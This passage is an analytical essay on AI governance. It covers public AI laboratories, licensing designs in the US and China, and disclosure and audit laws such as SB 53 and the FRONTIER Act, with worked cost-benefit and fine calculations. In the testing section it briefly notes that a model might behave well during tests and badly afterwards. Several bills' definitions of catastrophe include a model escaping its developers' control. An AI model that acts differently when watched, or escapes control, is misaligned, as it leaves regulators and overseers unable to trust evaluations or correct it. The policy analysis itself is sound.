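Better training methods halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, according to estimates that Woodward and Rogoyski cite. After two years, a public laboratory could match a former leader with an eighth of the computing power. But the cost of a leading training run has grown by a factor of 2.4 to 3.5 a year, so the newest models would become 6 to 12 times as expensive to train over the same two years. A public laboratory on a steady budget could keep matching older models but would never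 catch up with the newest ones.

An older model is good enough for many public services, such as translating residence permits or searching parliamentary records, and for much routine cyber defence, such as sorting through system logs. It may not be enough against the most capable attackers, who may have a newer model than the one protecting the network. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a country could adapt an open-weight model to its own language for less than $10 million, and that facilities to run models for sensitive government work would cost tens to low hundreds of millions. These facilities would also protect against a sudden loss of access. An office that ran its own model could have kept working when Anthropic switched off Fable 5 in June 2026.

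The case for building public models to gain expertise is weaker than it looks. Britain's AI Security Institute can test leading models, as it did with Kimi K3, although it has not trained a frontier model of its own. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate the cost of independent testing and training skilled staff at tens of millions of dollars a year. Building a model teaches engineers how training fails and what it costs, which helps them judge a company's claims. However, the Apertus engineers work at universities and a supercomputing centre, so a regulator benefits only if it can hire or consult them. Tran warns that regulators may have strong legal powers but too few qualified people to use them. Working on a model of Apertus's size may also teach engineers little about dangerous abilities that appear only in much larger models.

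### One chip supplier and the lesson of oil

Alps, JUPITER and much of India's subsidised capacity run on Nvidia chips, so a country can replace a foreign chatbot with its own and still depend on one American company for the hardware. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an index of national AI projects in which about 70 per cent involve a foreign partner, usually an American one.

Nvidia appeals to the wish for independence in its sales pitch. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, says that "every country needs sovereign AI". *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) compares this with how Western oil companies presented themselves in the Middle East in the twentieth century. Aramco, then American-owned, called its business in Saudi Arabia a partnership and promised that its technology would help build the nation.

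When oil-producing states nationalised production, they still needed foreign expertise because their workers had learned to operate particular suppliers' machines, while engineering and research stayed abroad. Yew and colleagues see a similar risk in AI training schemes. Nvidia has trained more than 100,000 developers in India, and its guide to building sovereign models relies on its NeMo software. The code is open, but using it in a finished service requires a licence that costs at least $4,500 per chip per year, or at least $4.5 million a year for a public service with 1,000 chips.

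Apertus fits part of this description. Coles and colleagues, who include an Nvidia employee, explain that the Swiss team adapted Nvidia's open training program, worked from Nvidia's software packages and wrote code specifically for its chips. Moving to another supplier would mean redoing some of that work. But the team changed the tools and published the results, so it learned more than how to operate a supplier's product. Yew and colleagues propose a related test, in which governments ask whether a project teaches skills that work with any supplier and whether local institutions can change the model without the supplier's tools.

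The comparison with oil has limits, as they acknowledge. Oil companies needed access to something the host country had, so its government could threaten to stop exports. AI suppliers sell countries something they lack, which leaves a government that wants chips with less to bargain with. The United States can also restrict chip sales. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that gave 18 allies preferential access to advanced chips and capped sales to most other countries, including Switzerland. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May, before its main provisions took effect. Such a cap could have delayed a successor to Alps, but it would not have disabled Alps itself, because Switzerland already had the chips.

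### What a public model cannot make a company do

Public AI projects are easier to hold to account than private ones. Outsiders can inspect the data behind Apertus and compare its behaviour with its charter, and legislators can question or cut its funding. Vincent and colleagues argue that citizens can take part in governing public AI more directly than in drafting technical regulations. How much they take part depends on the institution. Researchers lead Apertus, for example, and Swiss voters neither elect them nor vote on each release.

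Openness also carries a safety risk that would grow with the model's abilities. Anyone who downloads Apertus has to accept a usage policy, but the policy does not prevent them from altering the model. For a system well behind the frontier, the added danger is probably small. A public laboratory that reached the frontier would have to choose between publishing a model that attackers could misuse and keeping secrets from the people who had paid for it.

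A public model gives the state no more authority over OpenAI or Anthropic than a passive shareholding would. Customers who need the strongest system will keep buying it, and those who leave will leave over price, privacy or reliability. The danger a developer poses to people who are not its customers gives them little reason to switch. Public competition could encourage racing if private companies responded by releasing stronger models sooner.

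A government could get more influence from a public model by changing how it buys AI. It could require suppliers of translation or search tools to match the documentation that Apertus provides, and use the public model if none agreed. That threat would be credible for routine office work, where the public model is good enough. It would be much less credible for the most capable systems, for which the government has no substitute.

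## Licensing and approval before release

Licensing gives a government power over private developers, which a public model does not. A developer must show an authority that its model is acceptable before it can sell it, rather than leaving others to show afterwards that the model did harm.

The United States adopted this approach for medicines after a liquid medicine killed more than 100 people in 1937. It contained a poison used in antifreeze, and the company that sold it had checked only its flavour, appearance and smell. A 1938 law made companies submit evidence of safety before they sold a new drug. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed plan for approving AI models, compares the drug industry of the 1930s with frontier AI, where any testing before release was voluntary when the plan came out.

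Some developers have asked for rules of this kind. Altman told the US Senate in 2023 that OpenAI supported licensing requirements like those in other high-risk industries. According to a summary by Fudan University, Amodei proposed in June 2026 that tests modelled on aviation safety be mandatory and that the government have the power to block dangerous models. Licensing might protect the companies both men run from new competitors.

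### Five designs

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (Hawley and Blumenthal, 2025), a bill by a Republican and a Democratic senator, would have the US Department of Energy test every model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers could not release such a model unless they took part in the testing programme and gave the department what it asked for, including code, training data and parameters. The department would send the developer a report on the risks it found, but the developer could release the model whatever the results.

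Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) notes that the bill gives the department no new money or direct power to regulate, but predicts that the programme will turn into active regulation. The department would have 360 days to recommend a permanent system, possibly with licences. The bill went to a Senate committee in September 2025, and LegisLetter's *S. 2938* showed no further action by June 2026.

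Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat, wants every AI company to hold a federal charter, as national banks do. Companies that break the terms would "get shut down", according to her office's *Jayapal Introduces Legislative Framework Establishing National Charter System to Rein in AI* (2026). Companies worth $1 billion or more would need approval from Congress, and a new authority would approve smaller ones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Charters would need reapproval every ten years. High-risk systems would need separate approval after tests in isolated government facilities.

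The charter would also require executives to certify safety every quarter under penalty of perjury, boards to include a union representative, and companies such as Amazon to choose between cloud services and AI models (Saxena, 2026, *Rep. Jayapal Proposes Glass Steagall-Style Split Between AI Infrastructure and Systems*). Jayapal has published a framework but not yet a bill, and the framework does not define "AI company".

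Anthropic's draft bill, which reached the press in October 2026, would let developers release models without permission, but they would have to test the models, publish the findings and submit to regular reviews by outside evaluators. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department, which could then ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. No other agency could suspend the model. This is not strictly licensing, because the government would have to make its case before a model could be stopped. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival House bill.

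*Certified Safe* is the most demanding of the American designs, and its structure is based on the approval process for new aircraft types. A developer would need permission to train a model using more than 10²⁶ operations and a second permission to release it. During training, the regulator and the developer would write down the requirements the model must meet and plan an experiment for each one.

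China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* took effect in August 2023 and cover services offered to the public that could influence opinion. In practice, a company has to register with the internet regulator before launch. Under a 2024 technical standard, the company must test its model on at least 1,000 questions from a bank covering 31 kinds of risk, and at least 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5 per cent of those it ought to answer.

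| Design | What it covers | Who decides | If officials do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley and Blumenthal | Models above 10²⁶ operations | Nobody, since no model can fail | A developer that has cooperated may release |
| Jayapal | Every AI company | Congress or a new authority | The company may not operate |
| Anthropic | Very large models from large companies | A judge, at the Commerce Department's request | The developer may release |
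| *Certified Safe* | Models above 10²⁶ operations | A board within a federal agency | The developer may neither train nor release |
| China | Public services that could influence opinion | The internet regulator | The company may not launch |

An overworked or timid agency often does nothing, so whether most models are released can depend on the rule for what happens when the agency doesn't act. The 1938 drug law gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) 60 days to reject a drug, after which the company could sell it. In 1962 Congress extended the period to 180 days, required proof that drugs worked, and made companies wait for approval.

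China's system shows that a government can run this kind of check at scale without stopping its AI industry. The regulator had registered 302 services by the end of 2024, and Baidu opened its Ernie chatbot to everyone about two weeks after the rules took effect. The system provides much less evidence about whether such checks reduce catastrophic risk, because the first items on the standard's list concern political content, and a model that passes might still help an attacker break into a network.

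### From trigger to withdrawal

Every licensing rule needs a trigger that determines which models or companies it covers. Training computation is a convenient trigger because a developer can estimate it before training starts, but a fixed threshold goes out of date. *Certified Safe* notes that within about two years, a model with 7 billion parameters outperformed the best model of 2021, which had 280 billion. If the computation needed for a given ability halves every eight months, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today could be matched in two years with about 1.25 × 10²⁵, far below the Hawley–Blumenthal threshold. The Energy Secretary could propose a new definition, but Congress would have to approve it.

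Anthropic's proposal uses a lower threshold, 10²⁵ operations, and applies only to developers that earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research (The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*). This exempts small companies, including one that makes an open-weight model more dangerous by retraining it. A trigger based on capability, such as the ability to help make a biological weapon, would target the danger directly, but nobody can apply it until the model has been built and tested.

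*Certified Safe* proposes that developers include in their applications the model's design, a training timetable, safety measures, proof that the data centre is secure, and a forecast of the model's capabilities at several points during training. A developer that overestimates those capabilities pays for unnecessary precautions, while one that underestimates them risks having to pause. These incentives are sensible, but researchers can predict a model's average error much better than the appearance of a particular skill, so even an honest developer may be wrong about the ability that matters most.

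Testing is the weakest stage. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objected to a similar plan from OpenAI because evaluations for severe risks depend on methods that do not yet exist. A test can show that a model has a dangerous skill, but if the skill does not appear, the testers may only have prompted the model badly. *Certified Safe* adds that a developer could falsify its results, and that a model might behave well during tests and badly afterwards. Government testers can check for fraud if they have the model itself, which is one reason the Hawley–Blumenthal bill lets the Energy Department demand the model's parameters.

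American proposals disagree widely on how much risk is too much. In The Capitol Forum's *AI Companies Should Need a Federal Charter to Operate* (2026), Jayapal proposes banning the release of models that might escape their operators' control, contribute to weapons of mass destruction or "facilitate crime". Read literally, the crime criterion would ban every chatbot, since any of them can help a fraudster write a letter. Anthropic would let a court act only against a foreseeable, imminent risk of a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control causing more than $1 billion in damage, or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objects that this leaves out fraud and smaller disasters. The threshold also leaves open how likely the harm must be, which matters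 as much as its size when the catastrophe is rare.

After a model is approved, developers retrain it and connect it to new tools, and users find better ways to instruct it. *Certified Safe* gives the example of chain-of-thought prompting, or having a model reason step by step, which improved existing models as soon as researchers discovered it. Approval would therefore come with limits on how the developer may deploy the model and with continuing safety duties.

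Someone also has to check whether developers comply. Daniel Ho of Stanford University argues that tests before release are "not enough" without reports of what goes wrong afterwards. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill has no standing system for such reports, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The bill's minimum fine of $1 million a day probably would not hurt the largest companies, although Biometric Update considers it high enough to do so. Anthropic took in about $185 million a day in the third quarter of 2026, so the minimum fine would cost it roughly half of 1 per cent of its revenue.

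Withdrawal works only while the developer controls the model. When Anthropic suspended its two most advanced models in June 2026, they stayed off for nearly three weeks. Jayapal's framework would give the government its own "kill switch", according to Common Dreams' *Under Jayapal Bill, Every AI Company Would Need a Public Charter*. Neither a suspension nor a kill switch can recall an open-weight model, because users already have copies. A licensing authority would therefore have to settle any doubts about such a model before its release.

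### Harm before release

A rule that applies only at release cannot prevent harm during training or internal use, such as the Hugging Face break-in. Hawley and Blumenthal define deployment as giving access to someone outside the developer's custody, so a company could use an untested model for its own work without breaking the ban. The duty to cooperate starts earlier, when a developer takes steps to begin training, so the department could learn about the danger in time but would have no power to halt the work. China's rules also leave out models that a company does not offer to the public.

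*Certified Safe* would require the first permission before training, both for this reason and because a model could be stolen before it is sold. The model would then be tested periodically during training. Very large training runs are hard to hide because they cost so much. A company could more easily hide its own use of a finished model, and *Certified Safe* lists this among the main problems of enforcement. Inspectors would need access to the records of the company's computers, and employees who reported violations would need protection.

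The drawback of earlier control is that a regulator deciding before training must rely on a forecast. It may refuse a project that would have been harmless, or approve one whose dangers nobody expected.

### When approval pays for itself

The figures in this example are invented to show how the costs and benefits of review compare, and are not estimates of real risk. Suppose that releasing a dangerous model causes $50 billion of damage. A review costs $0.3 billion per model, catches 80 per cent of dangerous models and wrongly blocks 10 per cent of safe ones. Each safe model blocked costs $1 billion.

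Let *p* be the share of models that are dangerous. Each review then prevents, on average, 0.8 × 50 × *p* = 40*p* billion dollars of damage. Its own cost is $0.3 billion plus the average loss from blocking safe models, which is 0.1 × (1 − *p*) billion. The two sides are equal when:

*40p = 0.3 + 0.1(1 − p)*

This gives *p* = 0.4 ÷ 40.1, or about 1 per cent, so the review is worthwhile if more than one model in a hundred is dangerous.

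A government could also refuse every model without testing any. Refusing them all would prevent all the damage and save the cost of review, but the government would lose $1 billion for each safe model it refused. The table gives the share of dangerous models above which each policy becomes the better choice.

| Dangerous models caught | Safe models wrongly blocked | Review beats no review above | Refusing everything beats review above |
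|---|---|---|---|
| 95 per cent | 5 per cent | 0.7 per cent | 19 per cent |
| 80 per cent | 10 per cent | 1.0 per cent | 5.5 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 10 per cent | 1.6 per cent | 2.3 per cent |
| 20 per cent | 10 per cent | 4.0 per cent | 1.5 per cent |

With a good test, review is the best policy over a wide range. If the test catches half the dangerous models, that range almost disappears. With the worst test, review is never the best policy, because refusing everything becomes worthwhile before review does. Permanent refusal would probably cost far more than $1 billion per safe model, which would make refusing everything less attractive than it appears in the table.

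The result also depends on what a mistaken refusal costs. If wrongly blocking a safe model costs $10 billion, review is worthwhile only when more than 3.2 per cent of models are dangerous. A cost that size is plausible for a company with Anthropic's revenue, about $17 billion a quarter. Separately, if half the damage from dangerous models happens before release, a review at release prevents only half as much, and the original break-even share doubles from about 1 per cent to about 2 per cent.

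### What drug approval has cost and saved

Drug approval has the longest record of any system of approval before release, and has had large successes. In the early 1960s an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, repeatedly refused to approve thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe. Thalidomide caused severe birth defects in an estimated 10,000 children worldwide. *Certified Safe* cites 17 cases in the United States, where some doctors had received the drug for trials.

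The delays also cause harm that is harder to see. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman found that the number of new drugs reaching the American market fell by more than half after the 1962 law. He concluded that patients lost more from missing treatments than they gained from avoiding bad ones. The law was not the only possible cause, since drug innovation also slowed in other countries.

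A later reform gives a better measure of the harm caused by waiting. From 1992, drug companies paid fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers and decide faster. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (2008) that patients gained the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life from earlier access, and could have lost at most about 56,000 through drugs later withdrawn as unsafe. Because the FDA still examined every drug, the comparison supports staffing a regulator well rather than abolishing review.

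Rushing a review can also lead to worse decisions. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), by Daniel Carpenter and colleagues, reported that drugs approved just before an official deadline were more likely to have safety problems later, although FDA staff disputed some of the data. Even a careful review can miss harm that only wide use reveals. The FDA approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999, and its maker withdrew it in 2004. An FDA scientist, David Graham, and his colleagues estimated that the drug had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

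AI differs from medicine in one way that strengthens the case for approval before release and another that weakens it. A bad drug mostly injures people who take it, whereas a dangerous model could injure millions who never used it, which justifies more caution. But drug regulators can use randomised trials to calculate how often they will be wrong, while AI regulators have no comparable way to learn the error rates on which the break-even calculation depends.

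### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Both Amodei and *Certified Safe* recommend aviation as the model, and flying on American airlines became very safe under that system. Between February 2009 and January 2025, no US passenger airline had a crash that killed more than one person. Approval of aircraft designs was only part of the reason, along with pilot training, air traffic control and accident investigation.

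The Boeing 737 MAX shows how approval can fail. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does not have enough engineers to check every part of a new aircraft, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's own employees to certify parts on its behalf. In 2017, the FAA approved the plane with software Boeing had added that could push the nose down based on readings from a single sensor. Faulty readings set off the software on two planes, which crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

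The House Transportation Committee found in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) that a Boeing test pilot in a simulator had taken more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated by mistake. Boeing's safety analysis assumed four seconds. Some of the employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that anyone had told the agency. Thirty-nine per cent of the authorised employees who replied to an internal survey in 2016 said they had felt undue pressure.

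The FAA was also slow to ground the plane. After the first crash, an FAA analysis estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if the fault wasn't fixed. The agency let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and grounded it only after the second crash, when China, the European Union and others had already done so.

An AI regulator would face the same shortage of experts and would be tempted to rely on people the developers pay. Anthropic's draft would allow developers to pay their evaluators, provided the payment did not depend on the result. Boeing's experience suggests this safeguard is too weak, because an evaluator who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient even when the fee is fixed. The government could instead choose the evaluator and bill the developer.

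### Incumbents, capture and political abuse

A licence can protect established companies because much of its cost is the same for everyone. At the invented price of $0.3 billion, a review would cost OpenAI about 3 per cent of one quarter's revenue. It would cost a start-up with $500 million in annual sales 60 per cent of a full year's revenue. The same thing happened in medicine. Lacy Glenn Thomas found in *Regulation and Firm Size* (1990) that FDA rules sharply reduced the research productivity of small drug companies, while the largest ones gained sales because they faced less competition.

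Thresholds partly address this objection. A start-up training small models would pay nothing under Anthropic's proposal or *Certified Safe*, which also considers subsidies for smaller applicants. The problem returns when a newcomer nears the frontier and becomes a serious competitor. The government could then fund the review through a levy on all covered developers in proportion to their revenue, which would keep the newcomer's share small.

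Regulatory capture is harder to prevent. The regulator would depend on a handful of developers for information, and its staff might hope to work for them later. Developers also try to shape the rules. Anthropic spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Mother Jones. The blogger thezvi, in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, accuses the company of putting its business interests ahead of safety. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft bill was an early translation of the company's ideas and could be improved, as quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

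The advocacy group ARI (2026) proposes rules that would make regulatory capture harder. Government examiners would test models and inspect safety practices themselves, and the regulator could never lower a standard once it was set. The ban on lowering standards would stop an official friendly to the industry from weakening protections, but it would also preserve a standard that turned out to be useless. A safer version would let the regulator lower a standard after publishing its evidence and hearing objections from outside the industry.

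The opposite danger is that officials could use licensing to punish a company they dislike. Jayapal's plan is especially exposed to this because Congress would vote on whether OpenAI or Anthropic could stay in business. A company that had angered the majority party could lose its charter for reasons unrelated to safety. Bullock considers the emergency powers in Anthropic's draft weaker than those in the FRONTIER Act, but concedes that someone who takes safety seriously might prefer weaker powers if they distrusted the executive branch.

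Defenders of licensing can reply that officials already have such power and use it with fewer restraints. The Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026 without a licensing law. The government's voluntary 30-day reviews, described in Semafor's *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos*, produce no decision that a company could appeal. A licensing statute could set the criteria in advance and guarantee a quick hearing in court.

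The timing of that hearing determines who is harmed by a mistake. ARI would let the regulator act first in an emergency and have a judge review the order promptly, so a wrongly accused developer would lose some days of sales. Anthropic would have the judge rule first, which would protect a developer from a hostile president but leave a dangerous model in use until the ruling.

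## Disclosure rules and outside audits

Under a disclosure law, a developer can train and release a model without permission, but must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and report serious incidents to the authorities. Some of these laws also protect employees who report danger or wrongdoing, and some require the developer to open its records to an outside auditor. Harmless models avoid the delays of licensing, but the public has to rely on staff, auditors and officials to notice a dangerous model in time.

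Publishing a safety plan changes a developer's legal position even if few people read it. A company that quietly shortens its safety tests normally breaks no law. But if the law requires the company to follow its published plan, a prosecutor only has to prove that it did not run the tests it promised. The company writes the plan, however, and its lawyers have a reason to keep the promises vague.

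### From the developer to the public

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, show how the information is meant to be passed on.

| From | To | What they pass on | Sanction for failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Managers or the state | Warnings of danger | In California, employees can sue an employer that retaliates |
| Developer | Public | A safety plan, and a report on each new model | A fine for a missing or false document |
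| Developer | Regulator | Serious incidents | A fine for a late or missing report |
| Developer | Auditor | Records, systems and access to staff | Under the FRONTIER Act, a fine |
| Auditor | Regulator | Faults in the developer's safety work | Under the FRONTIER Act, loss of the auditor's licence |
| Regulator | Public | Summaries and edited reports | None |

Neither text penalises a regulator that receives a warning and ignores it. The public would also have trouble finding out, because California keeps individual incident reports confidential and publishes only an anonymised yearly summary, starting in 2027. One argument for secrecy is that a detailed account of a security flaw could help attackers.

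Evidence from corporate fraud suggests that employees are the most valuable source of information about wrongdoing. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010). Employees exposed 17 per cent of the cases, auditors 10 per cent and the main financial regulator 7 per cent. In health care, where whistleblowers can collect a share of the money the government recovers, employees exposed 41 per cent. In 82 per cent of the cases with a named employee, that person reported being fired, pushed out or moved to different duties after speaking up. SB 53 protects staff who work on serious risks and makes large developers set up an anonymous reporting channel, but it offers no reward.

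### The laws compared

| | Who is covered | Main duties | Maximum penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only for those earning over $500 million a year | Safety plan, model reports, incident reports within 15 days, whistleblower protection | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Developers above the same two thresholds | Safety plan, incident reports within 72 hours, registration with a state office | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | January 2027 |
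| EU AI Act | General-purpose models, with stricter duties normally above 10²⁵ operations | Technical documentation, and for the strongest models testing, risk reduction and incident reports | 3 per cent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties August 2025, fines August 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, in three tiers | Model and incident reports for all, plans and audits for larger developers | $1 million a day, or $10 million a day for defying an emergency order | Mostly a year after enactment |

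Illinois's SB 315, which the legislature passed in 2026, goes further than California's and New York's laws. IAPP's *A view from DC* identifies SB 315's requirement for independent third-party audits as the main difference.

Two other California bills, as written in 2025, concern auditors. Under SB 813, the state would approve private bodies to certify AI developers, and a certificate would help a developer defend itself in court. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency that takes complaints about misconduct. Neither bill would require a developer to hire an auditor.

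The definition of an incident matters as much as the deadline. In California, a developer has to report the theft of a model's parameters or a loss of control over a model only if someone dies or is injured as a result. The FRONTIER Act has no such condition, so officials would hear of a theft before anyone had used the stolen model to do harm.

The European Commission has the strongest powers of any regulator in the table. It can demand documents, test a model itself and, in the end, order a company to withdraw the model from the European market. A voluntary code of practice explains how to meet the stricter duties and calls for outside evaluators, with some exceptions. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. The Act still binds Meta, which has to find its own way to show that it complies.

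### What the FRONTIER Act would require

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026. Seven weeks earlier they had released a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, which people still confuse with the bill. In *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), for example, a Utah legislator criticises the bill for a three-year limit on state laws that was in the draft. The draft defined large developers as those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Cybersecurity Dive, and would have had the Commerce Department's existing AI testing centre license the auditors. It would also have protected whistleblowers, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The bill has no whistleblower section, although Obernolte sponsors a separate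 bill on the subject.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create a new post, an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, and sort developers by revenue and AI spending over the previous three years. Every developer of a model above 10²⁶ operations would publish a report with each release and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Those with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending would also publish a safety plan, hire an auditor once a year and report every three months on risks from models they use internally. Developers above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending would have to hire an independent verification organisation, a private body that the Under Secretary licenses. All five leading developers would probably fall into this top tier.

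The yearly auditor would check whether the developer followed its own plan, while the verification organisation would judge whether the plan and the work behind it are good enough. The bill defines "good enough" as making a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This standard is loose because a verifier who expects a model to speed up medical research could accept a higher chance of disaster than one who doubts it, and both could defend their conclusion.

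At least every six months, a verifier would report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not soften the findings first. The developer would have 14 days to explain how it would fix any faults, and the verifier would have another seven to judge whether the proposed fixes are adequate. Within 30 days of the report, the developer would send the government a summary that includes the verifier's judgement and publish an edited version of the report.

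Under the bill, a developer that explains itself on time but leaves the fault in place faces no penalty unless it has broken its own safety plan or a later regulation. The strongest response, which requires the verifier to alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, applies only when the danger is imminent. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes this kind of verification, supports the bill but wants the government to be able to make companies fix such faults earlier.

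The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds but not lower them. That may suit ordinary models that use ever more computation, but better training methods may also let developers build dangerous models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and covering those would require a new law.

### The power to suspend a model

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the training, release or internal use of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A catastrophe here means a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, and involves a weapon, certain crimes by a model acting without meaningful oversight, or a model escaping control. Because the power covers training and internal use, a company could not avoid it by not releasing a dangerous model.

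A provisional order could last 45 days and take effect before the Secretary had completed a full finding. The developer could ask for a hearing within 10 days, and the Commerce Department itself would issue a decision within 30 more. Except on constitutional claims, no court could review the order until the Secretary made it final. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only after reviewing the facts again.

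If a provisional order stopped all of Anthropic's sales for 45 days, the company would lose $8.3 billion in revenue, based on its third-quarter average of $185 million a day. An order against one model would cost it less. Anthropic therefore has a clear financial interest in requiring a judge's approval before any suspension, as its own draft bill would have done.

The bill would also make its procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This limit might have ruled out the export order that led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 in June, unless the Commerce Department had justified the order on other grounds.

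### Where the bill stands

The bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and in September Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December as part of a larger package (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Representative Suhas Subramanyam had pressed for a committee vote in September and, after the Hugging Face break-in, for new wording on keeping models contained (Kelley, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, 2026). On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised version that would let stronger state laws stand. The revised text had still not appeared ten days later (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026).

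If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the new Congress meets in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then hold both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Disclosure and outside audits may be the easiest part of AI policy to agree on. Representative Sam Liccardo told Saxena's publication that both large developers and safety advocates support them. In early December, however, AP found no consensus in Congress on which ideas would go into a final law.

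A competing bill from Representative Ted Lieu would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown. It would give companies 15 days to report an incident but fine them up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order, twice the FRONTIER Act's maximum (Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026)).

### Whether the fines are large enough

At the same rate, Anthropic takes in California's maximum fine of $1 million in about eight minutes. The FRONTIER Act's usual maximum of $1 million a day equals the minimum in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill. The FRONTIER Act's fine for failing to register is $10,000 a day, about five seconds of Anthropic's revenue. The European maximum of 3 per cent of annual revenue would be about $2 billion for Anthropic, or 11 days of revenue.

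A better comparison is with what a developer gains by breaking the rules. Suppose that Anthropic could release a new model a month early by skipping tests it had promised to run. Assume, for illustration, that the model adds 5 per cent to its monthly revenue of $5.7 billion, and that half of the extra $283 million is profit. The early release is then worth about $142 million. If *F* is the fine and *q* the chance of having to pay it, the fine removes the incentive only when:

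*q × F ≥ $142 million*

| Rule | Fine for a month's violation | Chance of paying needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| California | $1 million | No chance is high enough |
| New York, repeat violation | $3 million | No chance is high enough |
| FRONTIER Act | $30 million | No chance is high enough |
| FRONTIER Act, defying an emergency order | $300 million | 47 per cent |
| EU AI Act | About $2 billion | 7 per cent |

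Under the FRONTIER Act's ordinary fine, early release would still be profitable unless it raised the company's revenue by only about 1 per cent or less. If a prosecutor could show five violations at once, each lasting the whole month, the fine would rise to $150 million, enough to deter a company that was almost certain to be caught. The attorney general could also ask a court to order the developer to comply, which could cost the developer far more than the fine. European regulators rarely impose the maximum fine, so the Commission would need a better chance of catching violations than the table suggests.

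A flat fine falls hardest on small companies. A developer just above the bill's $50 million threshold earns about $46,000 a day, so the maximum daily fine would be 22 times its daily revenue. Setting the fine as a share of revenue, as the EU does, would avoid both problems.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Fines also depend on someone finding the violation. Under the FRONTIER Act, each of the largest developers would hire a verifier "of its choice", as the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, puts it. The bill bars financial ties between a developer and its yearly auditor and forbids payment that depends on the result, but an auditor would still want to be hired again, as under Anthropic's draft. The Under Secretary would write the conflict-of-interest rules for verifiers.

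The best evidence on this problem comes from Gujarat, India, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state regulator to test a different arrangement, and published the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They randomly divided 473 factories into two groups. One group went on choosing and paying its own auditors. In the other, the researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each factory and paid a fixed fee from a central fund. Technical staff took new readings at some factories to check the auditors' figures, and in the second year the auditors earned more if their figures were accurate.

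Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories broke the limit for airborne particles, when the true share was 59 per cent. Many of their readings fell just below the legal limit. Auditors under the new system were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. The factories' pollution also fell by about a fifth of a standard deviation, a measure of how much pollution varies between factories, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters.

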